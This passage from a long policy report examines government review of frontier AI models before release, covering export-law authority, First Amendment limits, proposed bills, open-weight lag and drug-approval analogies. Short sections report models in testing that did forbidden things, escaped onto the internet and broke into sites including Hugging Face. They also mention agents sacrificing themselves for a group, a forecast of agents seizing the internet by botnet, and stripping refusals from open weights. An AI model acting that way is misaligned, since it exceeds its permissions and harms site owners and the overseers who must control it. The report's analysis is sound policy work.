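The order does not define when the 30 days start, which matters if a developer sends a new version of the model halfway through. The 30-day period also did not limit the wait for GPT-5.6, which was already with partners. The order does not establish what happens when the time runs out, either. In practice, the default so far has been to hold the release, since OpenAI waited for approval and Fable 5 stayed off the market until Lutnick lifted his order.

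The government has given almost no reasons for its decisions. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026)), but the next developer can't tell from that what to do differently. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. If CAISI had published a finding on the Amazon technique, other developers could have checked their own models for the same weakness.

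A developer that disagrees has little formal recourse. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A company can still sue on the grounds that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. But it needs those officials' goodwill for its next launch, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

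The main testing body, CAISI, is also very small. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and other estimates put it at $15 million. The investigation into the Hugging Face break-in cost $400,000 for AI agents alone, so 25 like it would use up the smaller figure. The NSA has far more money and knows more about hacking, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear who should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

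Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and attention. The arrangement could also tempt staff to soften findings that would embarrass the president or a company he favours, and outsiders would not know because the findings are no longer public.

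### Is using a model an export?

BIS normally controls things that leave the country, such as chips or software. When a customer in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and only the answer leaves the country. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not have it yet.

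Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Anthropic's foreign engineers may be different, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. The order could therefore be lawful as applied to some of Anthropic's staff but unlawful as applied to its customers.

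Commerce's best answer is that selling access to a model may gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes work out a conventional program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt that version.

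The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

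Two doctrines would make the order harder to defend in court. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. Using an export statute to control AI releases in general might well be such a decision. The government would reply that courts usually give it more latitude on national security.

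No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order on 23 June but dropped its suit after the model became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Prior restraint

Congress could solve the problem of authority with a statute, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

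It is uncertain whether releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing of encryption source code, partly because officials had no firm deadline and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Publishing open weights resembles publishing source code. Selling an agent that can break into a network looks more like supplying a tool, which the government can regulate much more freely. A chatbot that answers questions about politics falls between the two.

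If a court treated a model's release as speech, the present arrangement would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, allows a licensing system only if the censor has the burden of proof, decides within a short and definite time, and gets the matter before a judge quickly. The present arrangement fails that test because its standard is secret, it has no clear deadline, and it allows almost no appeal. Calling it voluntary might not protect it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had only "advised" distributors which books it found objectionable and told them it could recommend prosecution, but the Supreme Court treated this as a prior restraint. A developer that delayed a launch at the government's request could make the same argument and quote Kessler's remark about his tools.

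The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly make a model's release conditional on changes to its political answers, which is the kind of abuse these rules exist to prevent. But the rules are hard to reconcile with caution about catastrophic risk. When a test is inconclusive, the high stakes are a reason to hold the model back, but under *Freedman* the government would have failed to meet its burden of proof and the release would go ahead. Congress could reduce the conflict by limiting review to abilities such as hacking and excluding a model's opinions.

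### Proposed repairs

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before its first release, and again after a substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would assess whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

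*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes a stricter system in which no frontier model reaches the public until a reviewer has judged it safe. The reviewer could be CAISI, funded with at least $100 million a year, or a private auditor licensed by the government. Sexton admits that private auditors paid by developers could approve models without real scrutiny, and that a government agency could take years over a decision or use its power for political ends. He wants decisions to be "time-bound" and reversible, but sets no deadline for a review and does not say what happens to a model if its review is late.

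He contrasts his plan with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would also license private auditors. Auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The Act would not require approval before release, so an unfinished audit would not delay a model.

Another proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), would keep the June order but divide the NSA's job. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, so no outside technical expert can catch a mistake. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and relevant staff, and they do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal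 agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

This would make the assessor more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time, and the order it builds on has no rule for reviews that run late.

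The Atlantic Council is more concerned with emergency orders like the one against Fable 5. It proposes that BIS be allowed to restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, with notice to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 19-day restriction on Fable 5 would have fit within that limit, but the government would have had to give written reasons for it.

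| Arrangement | What happens if the review is unfinished when time runs out |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The order has no rule |
| American AI Security Act | The developer may release the model, after 30 days or an extended 60 |
| Third Way's mandatory vetting | No deadline and no stated default |
| FRONTIER Act | Release does not depend on a finished review |
| Federation of American Scientists | Builds on the June order, which has no rule |
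| De Mooy's standards | Release, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons |

Release by default protects developers from a slow or hostile agency and gives the agency a reason to hurry, but it can do more harm than the reviews prevent. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model does harm equal to forty times the benefit B. Screening with the strong test gains society an average of 0.03 B per model, while releasing an untested model loses an average of 3 B. If the NSA left more than about one review in a hundred unfinished, the losses from the resulting releases would outweigh the gains from the other reviews. If the harm were only four times the benefit, an untested release would gain 0.6 B on average, and release by default would be better than an indefinite hold.

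A developer could also exploit the rule by sending its documents late and letting the review period run out. The simplest protection is to start the period only when the NSA has the complete file and a working model, and to have someone else settle disputes about whether the file is complete.

Congress could also choose a default between release and hold, under which trusted partners would get the model when the review deadline passed but the public would not. If this restricted release kept 30% of the benefit and 5% of the harm of full release, it would gain 0.1 B per unreviewed model in the high-stakes example, compared with nothing for a hold and a loss of 3 B for full release. The government would then need a second deadline, after which it would have to persuade a judge to keep the model from the public.

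## Partial release, later changes and models beyond the gate's reach

A developer can release a model partially by limiting it to trusted partners, offering the public a weaker version, requiring users to identify themselves, or widening access in stages. Each of these options produces evidence that tests before release cannot, but excludes some people.

### What partial release teaches, and whom it excludes

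Early-access partners show what skilled people can do with a model on real systems. After getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about as many security flaws in April 2026 (423) as in the previous 14 months combined (about 420), according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model was not the only cause, since Mozilla's engineers had also become much better at steering models and filtering out false leads, according to the company's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

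However, releasing a model only to vetted partners reveals little about misuse and leaves everyone else to defend their systems with weaker tools. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restrictions on Mythos denied defenders the best model just as attackers gained open-weight models that were nearly as good.

A weaker public version shows how often people ask for dangerous help and how well the safeguards resist those requests, but it can also frustrate legitimate users. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write that their security firm can plan around a model that openly refuses security work. They have more trouble with hidden restrictions, which make a model worse at a task without their being able to tell why. This is one reason they started testing open-weight models as replacements. Safeguards that are too broad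 may therefore push careful users towards models with hardly any safeguards.

Identity checks let a developer connect requests to a known customer. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and reviews them automatically. These records could expose an attacker who splits a job into steps that each look harmless. Keeping them also reduces customers' privacy, and a clinic whose rules forbid suppliers to keep its data can't use these models, though it can still use older ones.

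Developers can release even an open-weight model in stages. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was unusually good at hacking. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users.

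Z.ai can enforce that condition on its own service but not on downloaded copies. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but still did most ordinary tasks as before. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to publicise such faults, but AISI also found that people with a model's weights can often reverse its training to refuse. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model with its refusals removed, because some users will have that version.

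### Recall and the standard of proof

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June, but a developer that publishes weights loses this control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It also loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a user, or repair a safeguard after someone defeats it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

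The release threshold should reflect this difference. Suppose that if a hosted model is dangerous, the developer notices and withdraws it after a fraction f of the harm and the benefit has occurred. Releasing the model then brings, on average,

(1 − p) · B + p · f · (B − H)

which is above zero when

p < B / (B + f · (H − B))

Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so f is 1 and the threshold is still B/H, or 2.5% when the harm is forty times the benefit. If the developer withdraws a hosted model after 30% of the harm has occurred, the threshold rises to 7.9%. In the earlier example, a model that passed only the weak test had a 6.9% chance of being dangerous, so the developer could justify offering it as a service but not publishing its weights.

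Recall is much less useful when the harm comes all at once. If one good answer is enough to help somebody make a pathogen, withdrawing the model the next day is too late to prevent that harm, so a hosted model needs almost as much evidence that it is safe before release as an open one. Recall also depends on the developer noticing the problem and preventing theft of the weights.

Some users want a model that nobody can recall. AISI points out that open weights give them a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and let them run the model without sending their data to anyone. These benefits belong in B, so the stricter standard doesn't rule out every open release.

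### Before any release

A gate at public release does not cover a model that the developer is still testing or using internally. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported cases in which models in testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models got onto the internet and broke into sites, so far without serious consequences. Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

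In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to 12 months a similarly misbehaving group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of one AI company. A review just before launch would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

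Holding a model back from the public can also prolong internal use. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so the company and its partners had it for months before the public got a similar model.

An unreleased model can also help build its successor. Revista E&N's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a set of tests since October 2025 as they had before. METR thinks the use of AI in research probably explains much of the acceleration, though it is unsure how much. If a model with a hidden fault writes training code or grades its successor's answers, it could pass the fault on before anyone outside the company has examined either model.

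On 30 November Anthropic announced a trial rule to slow this process. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It may still use the model for safety and alignment work once it considers internal use safe. Amodei wants a law that sets an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones and lets an authority extend it.

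Fourteen days is far longer than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, so the rule could improve testing. It would slow research only slightly, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 25% faster, they would lose less than three days of progress by waiting.

A 90-day wait would change much more. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and, after one version in between, Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so its frontier models came out about 11 weeks apart on average. If training finishes at the same pace and every model counts as a large enough advance, each one's 90 days would still be running when its successor was ready. Anthropic would always have to do its capability research with a model at least one generation old.

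Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, and that the company itself decides which work counts as capability research and which as exempt safety work. An embedded assessor with access to computing logs could check when staff first used a model and for which jobs. The purpose of a job is harder to judge, since a better way to find errors in training data can make a model both safer and more capable.

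A developer can also decide separately whether to use a model internally, and set a separate standard of proof for that decision. Reuters reports that Anthropic has postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model. Limited internal use, like limited public release, could provide evidence about a model before the whole company relies on it.

### After clearance

When reviewers clear a model, their evidence covers the version they tested, used in the way they tested it. Both can change soon afterwards.

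GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 exploitation tasks, and GLM-5.2 did so in none. A rule that required a new review only when the base model changed would not have covered GLM-5.3.

A model can also do much more, without any change to its weights, when it is given more tokens to use. In a study reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research rated models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks the models complete half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus found that this measure has been doubling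 every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress.

New tools can have a similar effect, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can weaken refusals or add skills. Reviewers who test one agent also learn little about what a hundred will do together. Amodei describes agents in the Hugging Face incident as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

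Under the American AI Security Act, a "substantial modification" to a model would reopen its review. What counts as substantial should depend on how far below the risk threshold the model was when it passed. If the threshold is a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, a model at 2.4% has almost no room for change, while a model at 0.5% could become four times as risky and still qualify.

Reviewers could make this practical by stating the limits of their clearance, such as the tools, token budget and number of agents they tested. Developers would have to run new tests before exceeding those limits. They would also rerun a short set of tests after each update and compare the results with those of the last fully reviewed version. Comparing each update only with the previous one would let small changes accumulate unnoticed. Four updates that each added two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index would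 add eight in total, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

Some updates should go out immediately. If a developer finds a way to block a new jailbreak, holding the fix for a 30-day review would leave the flaw open to attackers. The developer could deploy the fix first and have the reviewer check afterwards that it changed nothing else.

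### How far behind open models are

If a gate covers only some developers, users can still get models from the others. The gate's effect therefore depends largely on how soon an open-weight model matches the closed model that a government is holding back.

The lag in general ability is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

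In hacking, open models were further behind. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer and found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on longer attacks in simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

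These estimates depend on the tests used. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from February 2026 in hacking but one from December 2025 overall, so it was less far behind in hacking than overall.

A downloaded model can also be hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, and that models small enough for a single server score noticeably lower. This gives some protection against amateurs. But Saxe expects criminals to sell access to open models over the internet, as they already sell malware, and their customers would not need chips of their own.

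### What a 30-day hold achieves

Suppose a government holds back a finished closed model for 30 days. The hold doesn't delay an equivalent open-weight model if its developers work independently. But it could delay them by up to 30 days if they need access to the closed model, for instance to train on its answers.

| Lag behind closed models | Open equivalent arrives, if developers work independently | Open equivalent arrives, if they need the released model | Part of the lag covered by the hold |
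|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi's weights came out: 64 days | Day 64 | Up to day 94 | 47% |
| General ability, on 3 December: 93 days | Day 93 | Up to day 123 | 32% |
| Hacking: six to seven months | Days 183 to 213 | Up to days 213 to 243 | 14% to 16% |

In every case, a 30-day hold ends before an equally capable open model arrives, so it keeps that level of ability from the public for a month. A six-month hold on general ability would probably be too long. If open developers work independently, the hold would keep the closed model from customers for its last three or four months, when anyone could download an equally capable open one.

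Defenders can use the time only if they have the model, but during the 30 days under the June executive order, only the government has it. A bank or browser maker has to make its repairs afterwards, in whatever time remains before the public gets the model or an open equivalent.

### Whether the delay is worth having

Some critics think open models make restrictions pointless. SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that those who restricted Mythos assumed this would slow adversaries' access to similar abilities, and that the release of GLM-5.2 in June suggested otherwise.

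That verdict was probably premature, because AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models older than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came much closer, building complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, restricting Mythos in April gave defenders a four- or five-month head start, though one benchmark cannot show that the two models would be equally useful in a real attack.

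In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argues that defenders should use frontier models to find and fix security flaws in the time they have left, and that getting the fixes onto people's computers is the hard part. Mozilla's work in April supports the first point, since its engineers fixed hundreds of flaws before attackers had an equally good open model.

Firefox also shows why delivering the fixes matters. Developers often publish a repair in their source code before users receive the update, and attackers can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release and the public code changes made since. The model built attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who visited a malicious web page. Each took 12 to 48 hours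 to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), and also used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work.

Months of early access let Mozilla remove many flaws from Firefox but did not make it safe from an open model. The problem extends beyond browsers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code, and it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

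The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly people install fixes. If the number of computers without a fix halves every 180 days, as it might for old hospital equipment, 11% have the fix after 30 days and about half have it after six months. If the number halves every 30 days instead, half have it after one month. In this example, installing fixes six times as fast is worth as much as five extra months of delay.

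To settle the argument, researchers would need to know how quickly organisations install fixes during a hold, and how many later attacks use flaws that early access could have removed. Counts of flaws found, like Mozilla's, are easier to get but measure only defenders' activity. A comparison of software makers with and without early access would be better evidence, if it accounted for differences in their engineers' skill and their spending on the search.

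Delay is less useful against biological risks, where there is no software to patch. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. A few months can be enough to fix a browser, but is rarely enough to develop a vaccine, test it and give it to a whole population.

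## How drugs, aircraft and medical devices are approved

Regulators have controlled the release of drugs, aircraft and medical devices for decades, long enough for researchers to study their mistakes. The three fields also differ in who decides. American drug regulators judge the evidence themselves, American aviation regulators let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, and Europe leaves approval of medical devices to private companies.

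| Part of the gate | Drugs (US) | Aircraft (US) | Higher-risk medical devices (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new drug, or a new use for an old one | A new design, or a major change to an approved one | The device's risk class |
| Evidence | Animal tests, then three phases of human trials | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against published standards | Design documents, clinical data and factory audits |
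| Decider | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the work | A private certifier |
| Payment | Taxes and applicants' fees | Taxes, but the manufacturer pays its own staff who check for the FAA | The manufacturer pays the certifier it chose |
| Clock | A target of 10 months, or six for priority drugs | No fixed deadline for the FAA | Mostly agreed with the certifier |
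| Follow-up | Side-effect reports, further trials, recalls | Fault reports, ordered repairs, grounding | Repeat audits; certificates expire within five years |

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine made with an untested, toxic solvent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Release was still the default, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected.

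Thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, reached the FDA in September 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor. Each time she judged the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60-day review period began again. She was worried about nerve damage; nobody yet knew that the drug harmed unborn children. When doctors in Germany and Australia made that connection in late 1961, thalidomide was still not on sale in the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the worldwide toll at 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths, and 20,000 children with deformities.

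Kelsey did not have to predict the harm, because the company had to supply convincing evidence and couldn't. But the company had already given the drug to about 20,000 Americans through doctors who were supposedly testing it, and at least 17 babies had birth defects as a result. An AI developer could avoid pre-deployment review in the same way by giving an unreviewed model to a long list of "trusted partners".

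In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. A company may now begin human trials 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA stops it, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A late review therefore exposes only trial volunteers, a few dozen at first, to an unreviewed drug. Similar rules for AI would open a model to trusted partners, but not to the public, when a review ran late.

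Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and benefit in growing numbers of patients. Most drugs never get as far as an application. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting counted 16,723 drugs that had entered human testing. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them (16.7%) to the FDA and abandoned many of the others, though some were still in development.

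### A different standard for each disease

The usual statistical standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether that figure makes sense for every disease.

Let c₁ be the harm to a patient from a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm from going without a drug that works. If p is the probability that the drug is useless, approval does less expected harm than rejection when

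p · c₁ < (1 − p) · c₂

or

p < c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, estimated both harms from American statistics on death and disability, on a scale where death counts as 1. It set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ was 0.71, so approval would make sense even if the drug were 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, which has better treatments, c₂ was 0.05 and the limit fell to 42%.

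They then looked for the trial that would do the least harm overall. A larger trial makes mistakes less likely, but it gives more volunteers a drug that may not work and delays an effective one for everyone else.

| Disease | Harm of going without a working drug (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
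| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version by Isakov and colleagues gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The exact figures depend on rough assumptions, including that each new drug has an even chance of working and that all of them have the same side effects. A regulator who thought most new drugs were ineffective would want stricter tests.

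An AI regulator could borrow the method, for example by accepting weaker evidence for a model that only hospital security teams will use. But the people who might suffer from a bad cancer drug are mostly the ones who might gain from a good one, and they can decide whether to take the risk, while people who lose power after a cyberattack never agreed to that risk. Approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer also does about a tenth as much harm as rejecting a good one, whereas the 2.5% release threshold used earlier for AI assumed harm forty times as large as the benefit.

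### Blame, and what companies choose to submit

Regulators face more pressure over approving a harmful drug than over delaying a useful one. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA scientist linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics of the agency point instead to beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached Americans late. One critic estimated that delaying a single beta-blocker led to more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting note that he had no rigorous method and that they knew of nobody who had checked the figure. Relatives of people who took Vioxx could complain to Congress, but hardly anyone knows that a relative died because a drug was not yet on sale.

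Suppose a regulator takes the blame for all of the harm from a bad approval but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit from a good one. Its risk threshold is then a tenth of society's, or 0.25% instead of 2.5%. In the earlier example, an AI model that passed the strong test had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so this regulator would hold it back even though society would want it released.

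Strictness also changes which products companies submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product's quality, defined as the chance that a test succeeds, and can run up to two public tests before applying. Suppose good products have an expected quality of 40% and weak ones 30%, and the regulator requires at least 41%. Under one weighting of the company's prior knowledge that the model allows, one successful test raises the expected quality of a good product to 45% and that of a weak one to 36%. A second success raises the weak product to 42%, just above the regulator's minimum.

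After one successful test, the regulator can't tell good products from weak ones. If at least 44% of products in development are good, those that have passed one test are good enough on average for the regulator to accept them all. If fewer are good, it has to reject some or all of the early applications. Companies with weak products then have to test again, and some give up. The regulator therefore gets better applications than if it approved everything that passed once, but it also rejects or delays some good products.

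One result is that raising the cost of applying lets more weak products through. A company with a poor product would hesitate to pay the higher cost, so the regulator finds applications more convincing and approves more of them.

When a drug company abandons a drug, the molecule usually goes unused and does little harm. An AI developer can still use an unreleased model internally, so very strict requirements for public release could move some of the danger inside the company.

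### Approvals before a deadline

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million a year the agency spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Decisions began to bunch up just before the deadlines. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

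The estimate is imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of the late approvals were withdrawn, with a 95% interval from under 3% to 36%. An FDA economist challenged the analysis. The researchers revised it that summer and still found the link, KFF Health News reported.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed drugs over a longer period and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts after last-minute approvals. They suspected that reviewers were cutting short the final discussions about labels and ways to manage risk. An agency has a reason to hurry because Congress can see a missed deadline immediately and cut the agency's budget, while the damage from a poor decision may take years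 to appear.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the first study, so he was not neutral, but the objection is serious because a drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, and so may be both riskier and more likely to come close to its deadline.

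Holidays offer a better test because their timing doesn't depend on how difficult a drug is to review. In research by Cohen, Gurun and Li, December accounted for about 15% of American approvals, nearly twice its share of the year, and the drugs approved in such surges led to more hospitalisations and deaths. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that the researchers found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review or that companies had timed their applications to benefit. They attributed 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year to rushed reviews. The range is wide and the evidence is again observational, but it makes the idea that approvals are hurried harder to dismiss.

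The same regulator can evidently be too cautious for most of the year and too hasty before a deadline or a holiday, depending on which mistake people will notice first. An AI reviewer with a 30-day limit would face similar pressure as the deadline approached. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* says that Cohen and his coauthors suggest spreading approvals more evenly and putting some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review. A holding tank would be easy to adapt to AI models, since selected partners could use a model in the meantime.

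### A drug-style regime for AI

After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators require approval before the release of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. High-risk uses, such as medicine, would need a second approval. The institute compared foundation models to the FDA's Class III medical devices, many of which support life or are implanted. It considered the models at least as complex and novel as these devices, with risks that could be just as severe.

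Much of the FDA's strength comes from its work before the final decision, when it agrees on the trial plan with the company, including what will count as success, and can inspect data and facilities. AI developers generally choose their own tests and pass marks, and can drop a test after seeing the score. Requiring them to register both before training finishes would fix much of that problem without a full licensing system.

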